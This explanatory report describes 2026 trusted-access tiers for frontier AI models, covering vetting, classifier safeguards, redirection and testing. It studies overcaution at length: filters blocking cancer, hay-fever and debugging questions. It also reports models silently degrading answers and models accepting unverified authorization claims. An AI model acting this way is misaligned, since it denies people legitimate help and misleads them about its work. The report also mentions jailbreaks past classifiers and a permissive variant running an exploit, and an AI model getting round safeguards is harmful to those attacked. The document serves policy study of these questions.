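# Verified-user and trusted-access tiers in the staged deployment of frontier AI models

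## What trusted-access tiers are and the problem they address

A trusted-access tier is a level of an AI service in which the developer relaxes some safeguards, only for users it has vetted. As of late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both offer their most capable models this way. Any customer can use the general-access tier, which has full safeguards. A biologist, or a penetration tester whom a company pays to break into its own systems, can apply for a version that will help with more tasks in their field.

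Most of these programs concern cybersecurity, where defenders and criminals can make the same request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 7, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a working exploit for CVE-2025-55182. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and the CVE number identifies the flaw in a public catalog. This flaw is in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, and it lets an outsider run commands on someone else's server. A security team that has just installed the fix may want the exploit so it can attack its own test server and see whether the fix works. A criminal may want it to attack servers whose owners have not installed the fix.

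GPT-5.5's answer depended on the user's account. The default version either flagged the chat or declined to write the exploit, and offered safer help such as a scanner for affected software versions. For a user in Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's vetting program, it wrote the exploit, a vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions. A second request was to run the exploit against a live web address, using a harmless command that only reports what system the machine runs. GPT-5.5 declined this request even for the vetted user. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stronger verification, carried out the request against a test service.

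OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched the program in February, gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may intend to repair the code or to attack it, and the model cannot tell whose code it is. A criminal can just as easily add "I am authorized to test this system". Reading the request more carefully would not help, because the facts that would settle the matter lie outside the conversation: who the user is, which systems they are targeting, and whether the owner of those systems has agreed. Developers therefore began to assess users as well as their requests.

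Developers can recognize some requests as malicious without knowing who the user is. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything with a stated malicious intent at every level of its *Cyber Verification Program*. But which requests count as clearly malicious can change. In February OpenAI listed credential theft among the clearly malicious requests its models are trained to refuse. In August it showed a new model for vetted users helping with a tool that bypasses the macOS password store's prompts and decrypts a browser's cookies, which are often enough to get into someone's accounts. Professional attack teams need such tools, so a developer that has vetted a user can treat as legitimate some work that it would refuse from a stranger.

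### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A dual-use capability is one that people can use for protective or scientific work and also for attacks. The ability to write exploits is one example. Another is knowledge of how a pathogen spreads, which can help people stop it or make it worse.

Developers restrain such capabilities mainly by training the model to refuse and by adding a safeguard classifier, a separate system that checks requests and outputs and blocks or redirects those it classifies as risky. A false block is a legitimate request that a safeguard stops. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to detect and stop jailbreaks, but government testers from the United States and Britain found a range of weaknesses in them before and after release,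 according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has decided in advance to require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, set two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) rates the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model High for cybersecurity but below Critical.

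Identity verification means checking that applicants are who they say they are. A know-your-customer (KYC) check also looks into who the customer is and what they want the service for. Anthropic's program includes both. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organizations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and how they will use the model. OpenAI opened a security program called Daybreak in May 2026. Its help page lists identity, risk and intended use among the factors OpenAI considers, along with the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. An honest applicant could fail this last criterion because it is a judgment of merit.

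### Four ways to handle a dangerous capability

A developer whose model crosses a threshold for a dangerous capability can withhold the model, release it with that capability blocked, release the capability only to vetted users, or release the full model to everyone.

Withholding a model keeps it from both attackers and defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI took this course for a time in August 2026, when it delayed its Astra model after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. The downside depends on how long other developers take to catch up. OpenAI had predicted in February that many models with strong cyber abilities would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If that is right, withholding only delays attackers' access to such abilities, and defenders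 who cannot use the model cannot make good use of the delay. Software makers can only repair flaws they know about, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company kept from the public in April 2026, gives an idea of what defenders would miss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported Anthropic's statement that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within weeks, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security.

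A developer can block a model's dangerous capability and release the rest to the public. Anthropic did this with its Fable models. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page explains that a model as capable as Mythos Preview could help people create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, so the general version has safeguards that block or limit it in those areas. Such safeguards also block legitimate work by defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models stop most cyber work, and Axios found defenders complaining of high refusal rates across the industry. In August, OpenAI published results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its public safeguards on, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained for vetted users, completed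 95.0%. OpenAI chose those requests because they are high-risk, so the figures do not show how often safeguards interrupt a security team's ordinary work.

Attackers can still get whatever a jailbreak can unlock. The developer can make the classifier stricter to stop more of them, but it will also block more legitimate work. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that building safeguards both strong and precise enough for a model like Mythos was a major challenge, and that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet done so. The broad blocks on Fable are consistent with this, since they give up precision to gain strength.

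Vetted release lets a developer keep the public version strict and still serve people who need the capability, but vetting produces two kinds of mistake. A false rejection leaves a legitimate applicant with the blocked version, while a false admission gives a malicious applicant a model with weaker safeguards than the public version has. A thief who takes over an approved account gets the same access. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, both from misuse by people and from misbehavior by the model itself. A developer can reduce the exposure by selling customers the model's results without letting them prompt it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that, since August 2026, business customers have been able to get this kind of access to Mythos 5, which scans their code and returns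 a list of flaws with suggested patches.

Vetted release also has a downside for market competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which security firms can use the best tools, in an industry where competitive advantage used to come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure.

Full release gives a model to every defender, including the volunteer who maintains a small piece of software and would never apply for access, but also to every attacker on the same day. Attackers were already using much weaker models. Nolan recalls that in 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents against roughly 30 targets, with the AI handling most of the tactical work. The case for full release is stronger when equally capable models are already available, because restricting access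 then burdens defenders and denies attackers little. The case is weak for a model well ahead of the others, because defenders need time to fix the flaws it can find, and an attacker needs only one that they haven't fixed.

In practice, developers combine the second and third choices. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic gives the Mythos version only to vetted users. OpenAI chose a similar split for Astra. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported on September 1 that a broad release was near but that only a limited group would have the model's full power. Whether the combination is better than simple blocking depends on whether checking users separates attackers from defenders better than classifying their requests does, and on whether attackers who fail the check can find an equally good model elsewhere.

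### Where the idea came from

The general idea predates the models that now depend on it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers consider how people should access the technology as well as which parts of their research to publish. A trained model is both information, in a file that people can copy, and a tool that they can use. Shevlane argued that withholding some of the information works poorly for a dual-use technology, because no amount of it enables only the good uses. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and gained full use of it. A developer also cannot take back a file after sharing it, or stop recipients from passing it on.

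Shevlane proposed keeping the model on the developer's own servers and letting people use it there. The developer can then watch how people use the model, change the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. This requires two kinds of controls. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model. Use controls govern who may do what with it, and can be part of the software or the procedure for getting access. For instance, a developer can keep a language model from making medical diagnoses by vetting users and turning away those who want it for diagnosis, instead of removing medical text from its training data. Shevlane also mentioned tiered access for different types of user. The tiers of 2026 loosen the software controls where vetting takes their place, as the next section describes.

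Shevlane raises the objection that trusted access concentrates power in AI companies, which also have commercial interests. One reply is that open release doesn't distribute that power either, because it lets each user act freely but gives them no say in the common rules. Another is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. Shevlane grants that only such a wider framework would distribute the developer's power, so the objection still applies wherever a company alone decides who gets access.

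The checks are modeled on know-your-customer (KYC) practices, which the banking industry developed to verify clients' identities. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending these practices to companies that rent out computing power for training AI. American cloud providers then had no duty to verify who was using their advanced chips, so a foreign military that could not legally buy the chips could rent time on them. Under the proposal, the US government would set a threshold of total computation. Providers would identify customers above it, look for fraud, keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The government could also require providers to refuse some customers. Like Shevlane, Egan and Heim valued a provider's ability to cut off remote access at any time, whereas nobody can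 recall an exported chip.

Their scheme was meant to identify people building dangerous models and did not cover the use of finished models, whereas today's trusted-access tiers check the people who use them. It also relied on a legal duty and on reports to the government, while the tiers began as company programs under terms the companies wrote.

### The main programs of 2026

- Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), OpenAI, February 5: fewer refusals on defensive security work for users who pass an identity and trust check.
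- Project Glasswing, Anthropic, April 7: Mythos Preview for about 50 organizations that build or secure critical software.
- Cyber Verification Program (CVP), Anthropic, running by about April: reduced cyber safeguards for vetted users, with three tiers since October 6, when it absorbed Glasswing according to Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.
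- Daybreak, OpenAI, May (the launch date in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026)): security models and tools for approved defenders, with Blue and Red tiers since August 10.
- Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI, May 29: access to the GPT-Rosalind model for vetted developers and US government partners, under OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.
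- Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), Anthropic, open by November: advanced biology capabilities, including Mythos 5.2, for vetted researchers.
- OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*: a less restricted service for selected institutions that already have contracts with the company.

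## How one model is served at several levels of capability

A developer can restrict a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, adding a safeguard classifier, or designing a product that gives the user no way to make such requests. Developers build tiers by changing these restrictions for some accounts but not others. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were using six methods of doing this, often several in one program.

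### The same weights under two safeguard settings

Anthropic serves one model in two versions, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which Anthropic published on November 9, lists the same price for both.

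The two versions differ in the checks around the model. For cybersecurity, a small detector called a probe screens all of Fable's traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the values it computes while handling a request. The probe passes anything that looks cyber-related to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

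In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories of cyber work that it trains these classifiers to tell apart:

- Prohibited use, such as ransomware, malware development and sabotage of physical equipment. Fable 5 blocks all of it.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, writing exploits and moving from one compromised machine to the next. Fable 5 blocks this too.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning systems that are open to the public. Fable 5 allows many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
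- Benign use, such as debugging, log analysis and taking malware apart to study it. Anthropic regards any block here as a mistake.

Security professionals do work in the high-risk category every day, but Anthropic expected to keep blocking that category until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". The prohibited list also includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software. Anthropic prohibited them because they can do great harm and are often used in real attacks.

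Anthropic relaxes safeguards separately for each field. A security team in the Cyber Verification Program (CVP) is still subject to the biology safeguards, and a biologist in the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP) is still subject to the cyber ones. A malicious applicant admitted to one program would therefore not gain the capabilities that the other unlocks.

The weakness of this method is that anyone who jailbreaks Fable's classifiers reaches the same model that vetted users have. To reduce this risk, Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still gets only harmless help. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the extra blocks to frustrate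 users.

### Redirecting a request to a weaker model

When Fable's classifiers flag a request, a less capable model usually answers it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it used Claude Opus 4.8 for flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). With Fable 5.1, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

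A user whose request is redirected to a weaker model still gets an answer, often a good one. CyberScoop observed that people whose requests went to Opus 4.8 would still have impressive, though not unique, cyber capabilities. Redirection lets the developer limit the public to capabilities that an existing public model already provides. Anthropic found that its classifiers fired consistently on all its tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. The limit fails when the classifier misses a request, and it does not protect against harmful requests that the weaker model can fulfill and does not refuse.

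A developer can also weaken a model's answers without telling the user. Fable 5 launched with safeguards that did this for a different purpose, to slow the work of rival AI developers. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on tasks such as designing AI chips or building systems to train large models. Anthropic estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies, and Anthropic dropped the policy after widespread protest from researchers.

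Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguards in an apology reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Users can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and cause few false blocks. Anthropic warned that making the safeguards visible would mean more false blocks until it improved the classifiers. That is a real drawback, but secrecy was worse because neither a user who got a poor answer nor anyone testing the model could tell whether the model had answered at its full capability.

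### False blocks

Redirection was publicly controversial as soon as Fable 5 came out. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, complained that the model would not help people working on cancer. In tests by The Verge, as summarized by AIChief, Fable would not explain what causes hay fever or how asthma medicine works, but it did answer "what is DNA".

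*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the first days after launch. The researchers took the alphabetically first 500 questions from a standard set of health questions that the public searches for, and entered each into Fable 5 once. Fable sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8, including 88.9% of the questions about cancer and 79.3% of those about reproductive health. It redirected 95% of the questions containing the word "survive" and none of those about treatment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 218 of the 243 redirected questions. The researchers concluded that the filter was reacting to the names of diseases and the framing of questions rather than to unsafe intent.

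A smaller test by a pseudonymous author, seconds0, supports the same conclusion. Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice exam questions, including all 15 in high-school biology but only 11 of 15 in virology, where the danger is greater. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that the classifier blocks virology less often than high-school biology, but it was clearly not separating dangerous biology from schoolwork.

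Anthropic reported early on that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no redirection. This is compatible with the outside tests because the figure is an average across all users and tasks. The biology filter might never affect a programmer but could affect a nurse several times a day.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Such a classifier is hard to build because good and bad projects can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A capable attacker can present dangerous work as research of this kind.

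To narrow the classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what it should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's own testing, the new version reduced biology-related redirections across its products by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the figure more narrowly, as an 85% drop in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both figures are relative, so users cannot work out from them how often redirections still happen. If the cut applied evenly to the questions that Adiniaev and colleagues asked, Fable 5 would still redirect about 7% of them.

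Defenders had similar complaints about the cyber safeguards. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, found that Fable 5 routed requests for routine incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8, according to a CSO report republished by longform.social. After researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards in June, Anthropic added a stricter classifier, which made the problem worse for a while. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

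In September, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Anthropic also described this as 60% fewer false positives, but interventions include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and their number also falls when a developer allows more. Anthropic did allow more with Fable 5.1, which may search source code for vulnerabilities but may not write exploits for them. Some of the drop may also come from undoing the summer's extra blocks. Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, and they block more coding that is purely defensive.

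Better classifiers can remove the mistakes about hay fever and debugging, but they cannot help a virologist or a penetration tester in the same way, because the classifier has already labeled those requests correctly. As of August, Fable 5 still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Fable 5.1 redirects requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and finding flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic treats compiled programs differently from source code because attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source. These are false blocks for legitimate professionals too, and the strongest reason for having tiers is that the developer cannot lift them for everyone without also lifting them for attackers.

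### Loosening classifiers for approved accounts

The simplest way to lift these blocks for a legitimate user is to change the classifier's settings for that customer. Anthropic did this for Fintable, a financial software company, which published its approval email of September 2. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) says that Anthropic will no longer, by default, block "dual-use cybersecurity activities" such as basic penetration testing. The change covers one Anthropic account, and any other accounts the applicant has need their own applications.

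The CVP then had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. The three levels that Anthropic introduced in October also include Mythos:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, and sorting and confirming reported vulnerabilities.
- Red Team Access covers authorized penetration testing, exploit development and the building of offensive tools.
- Specialized Access covers authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and the systems that move money between banks.

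All three prohibit mass destruction of data or devices, damage in the physical world, and election interference, along with the clearly malicious uses that Anthropic bans everywhere.

As of May 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) similarly gave approved defenders fewer classifier refusals when they analyzed malware, reverse-engineered compiled programs or checked that a patch worked. OpenAI still blocked requests for help with stealing credentials, evading detection, maintaining access to a compromised system, deploying malware and attacking third parties.

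Access is set by account, and one account may have many users. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval covers everyone in the organization, while larger customers can limit it to particular roles or workspaces. Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows.

Loosening a classifier also means relying more on the model's own judgment. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 somewhat more readily accepted claims of authorization that it could not verify than Opus 5 did. If a vetted user says that a client has agreed to a test, the identity check does not show whether that is true.

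### One request at three levels

OpenAI's comparison of May 7, 2026, shows when loosening a classifier is no longer enough. It uses the two requests described earlier, first to write an exploit and then to try it on a live web address.

| Access level | Intended work | Write the exploit | Try it on a live address |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | General, programming and office work | Flags the chat, or declines and offers safer help | No example given |
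| GPT-5.5 with TAC | Code review, malware analysis, patch validation | Agrees, with a test server to try it on | Declines, and offers to check systems the user owns |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorized red teaming and penetration testing | No example given | Agrees, and confirms the result on a test service |

At the default level, the system around the model produces the flag, and the model itself writes the refusal. Under TAC, the first request triggers neither. When the user then names a live address, no flag appears, but GPT-5.5 writes a refusal. This suggests that the remaining restraint comes from the model's training, which classifier settings do not change.

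GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted the same request. The prompt contained only a web address, with no evidence that the user owned it or had permission to test it. Whether the answer was safe therefore depended on what OpenAI had established about the customer and how closely it monitored their use. OpenAI picked the two prompts in this comparison to illustrate the levels, so the comparison does not measure how often the model accepts or refuses requests at each level.

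### Training a variant to refuse less

GPT-5.5-Cyber is a separate variant that OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive on security tasks. OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to do better on every cyber test, so vetted customers mainly gain fewer refusals. OpenAI recommended that most defenders start with ordinary GPT-5.5 under TAC and move to the variant only if GPT-5.5 still refused work they were authorized to do.

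This method removes refusals that loosening a classifier would leave in place. It also removes one layer of defense against wrongly admitted users and stolen accounts, so OpenAI paired the variant with stronger verification, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI also has to test the variant separately, because training can change a model's behavior in ways that changing an outside filter cannot.

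### A stricter boundary for accounts judged high-risk

OpenAI also serves some users at a level below the general one. It trained GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, so that it could adjust which requests the model refuses for particular users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's monitoring considers more context for these users, which helps it catch misuse that no single message would reveal.

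Customers do not apply for this level. It lets OpenAI be stricter with suspicious accounts without imposing the same limits on everyone else or asking every customer for an ID. OpenAI also doesn't need a second model, since one set of weights can follow either set of limits.

This approach depends on how well the company judges risk. A new account has little history to judge, so an attacker who has been flagged can try again under another name. Legitimate security researchers can be flagged by mistake because their work looks like an attacker's. OpenAI warned before the launch that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

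### Products that return only a result

All the methods so far let the user write the prompts. Anthropic argued in August 2026 that the riskiest behavior occurs when users have this direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harm. A product can instead run the powerful model in the background for one defined task and give the user only the finished result, such as a patch or a security alert.

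Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, runs on Mythos without giving customers a way to prompt the model. It rates each flaw for severity and confidence, and a person must approve every patch it suggests. Customers who want to work on a fix interactively can do so in Claude Code, which uses the models their organization already has.

Under the CVP rules of October 2026, a member company can also apply to offer what Anthropic calls a constrained product, whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. A security firm can apply to have its own staff use Claude for a client if the staff review the work and the client receives only the finished version. Anthropic was not yet accepting products that let customers prompt the model.

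This method can reach far more defenders than individual vetting, but its results may also help attackers. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch that fixes the flaw. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, but anyone can download an open-source project's code. A new flaw in a popular project would interest criminals as much as it would interest the maintainers. The method is also of little use to penetration testers, who have to direct the model step by step.

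### Testing each tier separately

When a model has several levels of capability, a single test score no longer describes what all its users can do. OpenAI, for example, built a test from 20 recently disclosed, high-severity flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and published Astra's success at exploiting them. It noted that the results reflect access through Daybreak Blue, a tier for approved defenders, and "not the default production configuration". The results therefore showed far more capability than ordinary customers would get. On the day OpenAI published them, it planned to give advanced cyber access to a small group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue members later.

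Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. In one test, the model tried to turn crashes from an old version of Firefox, which lacked some of the browser's usual defenses, into working exploits. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic published no equivalent results for Fable 5.1, saying that redirection makes it perform like Opus 4.8. In June, it had tested Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests outright, and the model made no progress on cyberattack tasks. Those tests did not include attempts to get around the safeguards, so the results apply to users who ask directly and accept a refusal.

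Safeguards also affect scores on ordinary benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. Anthropic had left Fable's safeguards on, and Opus 4.8 completed the tasks that those safeguards flagged as cybersecurity. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Fable scored zero on every task that triggered a safeguard.

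Which setting to test depends on the question. Anthropic holds that testing the model without safeguards matters most for assessing risk, because it shows what the model can do and what people with cyber access to Mythos have available. Results from that setting are a sound basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Customers choosing a product, and anyone judging whether a tier is safe to offer to more people, need results for the tier in question. Since October, members with Defense Access have been able to use Mythos to confirm vulnerabilities, but exploit development requires Red Team Access. The Firefox score therefore overstates what a member with Defense Access can do, and the score of a redirected Fable understates it.

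## How cybersecurity applicants are vetted

Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their entry rules for security work in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic publishes what evidence it accepts from each kind of applicant to its Cyber Verification Program (CVP), so an outsider can follow an application from start to decision. The program's current rules date from October 6, with some changes made by early December.

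### Applying to Anthropic's program

The applicant signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal with the account that will use the program and must choose to verify as either a business or an individual. A company sends one application through an administrator, and its employees do not apply separately. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access.

Applicants then go through the identity check described earlier. They show a photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie, and organizations provide registration details. Anthropic accepts only a physical ID, not a photocopy, and anyone applying for an organization must also show their ID.

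Organizations describe their security work and attest that they have certain security controls. For Defense Access, these controls are multi-factor login and replacing API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. The higher tiers add others, including background checks on staff. Anthropic can enforce key replacement through its own software, but it relies mainly on the organization's statement for background checks.

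Applying was simpler before October. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), van de Meer, who writes a German security blog, describes applying in September after a classifier interrupted a programming session that had no offensive purpose. The application required a photo ID check, a form with a few questions about the work, and some publicly verifiable evidence, for which van de Meer gave the blog and some public profiles. Anthropic's safeguards team then reviewed the application. At the time, one level of access covered basic penetration testing, red teaming (imitating a real attacker's campaign with the target's permission) and bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws.

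The October rules divide this work among three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
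| Evidence | Identity or business verification, and a description of the work | Also credentials or a track record, depending on the type of applicant | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations; individual access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target decision time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

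These times are targets. In early December, Red Team reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. When the program opened in October, Anthropic had aimed to answer every application within seven business days.

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. A company with its own red team must prove that it runs a serious security program. It can do so with the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a certificate from an outside security audit, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. It must also name the testing team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide one sign of the team's skill, such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. A government red team must meet the same requirements, except that it doesn't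 have to prove it runs a security program.

A firm that sells security testing must show just one of the following in its own name: accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership in FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), authority to assign CVE numbers to newly found flaws, or a recent CVE credit, which publicly names the firm as the finder of a flaw. Smaller firms that have none of these can take a separate route with four requirements.

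Anthropic requires applicants for Specialized Access to show that they have authority to test critical infrastructure and to describe the activities they cannot carry out with Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access. It reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check without relying on the applicant, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification body's directory. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence has to match the person or organization under review.

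### What the evidence can establish

Reviewers vetting a security professional can try to establish the applicant's identity, organizational affiliation, competence, intent, and authority over the systems to be tested. An applicant can have excellent evidence for one of these and none for another.

Photo ID and selfies bear on identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grades such checks in its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, whose current, fourth revision dates from 2025. It defines three identity assurance levels:

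- At level 1, the service checks the applicant's basic details against a credible source and takes some step to link them to the applicant. This makes it harder to sign up in bulk under invented names.
- Level 2 requires stronger evidence and a stricter check that it is genuine and belongs to the applicant. One way to do this is to compare the applicant's face with the photo on the ID. Level 2 is meant to stop basic forgeries and the use of stolen documents.
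- Level 3 adds a session at a physical site, where a trained agent attends to the applicant and the service records a biometric, such as a face image or fingerprint.

An email address and a working payment card would not meet even level 1. A photo ID with a live selfie resembles level 2, but whether a particular check meets that standard depends on how well it detects forged documents and faked video, which Anthropic's program rules do not address. Under those rules, applicants "may" have to take the selfie. Without it, little connects the ID to the person holding it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists an in-person session, so a good forgery only has to pass a remote check. Even level 3 would not stop a criminal group from paying someone with a clean record to apply under their own name.

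An applicant's affiliation with a company is harder to prove than the company's existence, because a registration number is often public and anyone can copy it. Anthropic therefore asks organizations to apply from an account on their own email domain, where they have one, and accepts applications only from an administrator of the organization's Claude account. This gives reasonable evidence that the applicant works there, but less evidence about the colleagues who will share the access. An approved organization can add users up to the tier's limit without a new application. At the two higher tiers, added users must belong to the team named in the application, but the employer decides who is on that team. For most of the 75 possible users, Anthropic relies on the employer's judgment and background checks.

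The best evidence applicants can offer is of their competence. A certification such as OSCP requires the candidate to break into a set of test machines in a timed exam, and public databases record who found which flaw. Criminals can also be competent, so evidence of skill is useful mainly because it supports the applicant's story. Someone who claims to run a testing business, for example, should have reports, certificates or clients. Requiring such evidence may also keep out unskilled attackers, who arguably gain more from a capable model than those who could already write the exploit themselves.

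Security testers need permission for each test, so vetting them once at admission cannot establish that they will always have it. A penetration tester may have permission to attack a client's servers this week but not next month. An in-house team's confirmation that someone approves each test in advance shows that the company has a procedure, but not that anyone followed it for a particular target. A testing firm's redacted contract shows only that one past client gave permission. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, which leaves users responsible for having that permission.

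No document proves intent, so the developer has to infer it from the other four. A steady job, real clients and years of responsibly reported flaws make an honest purpose more likely, but someone with all of these may still plan to misuse the model, or decide to after approval. The only direct evidence is the applicant's description of the planned work, and a malicious applicant will describe something harmless. OpenAI expects identity checks and questions about use, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse substantially but not to prevent all of it, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form for businesses.

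Vetting can still deter people from misusing their access. A user whose passport is on file risks more by launching an attack than an anonymous user does, because investigators would have an identity to start from. Lying on the form also carries legal risk at OpenAI, where a business's answers and attestations become part of its contract with the company. Both deterrents work best on people with a reputation and assets to protect, and do little against someone who uses a stolen identity or lives where the police will not act.

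### How OpenAI's rules compare

OpenAI now also calls its overall Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) program Daybreak Access. When it introduced the Blue and Red tiers in August, it also announced plans to strengthen the barriers to unauthorized users, according to SiliconANGLE.

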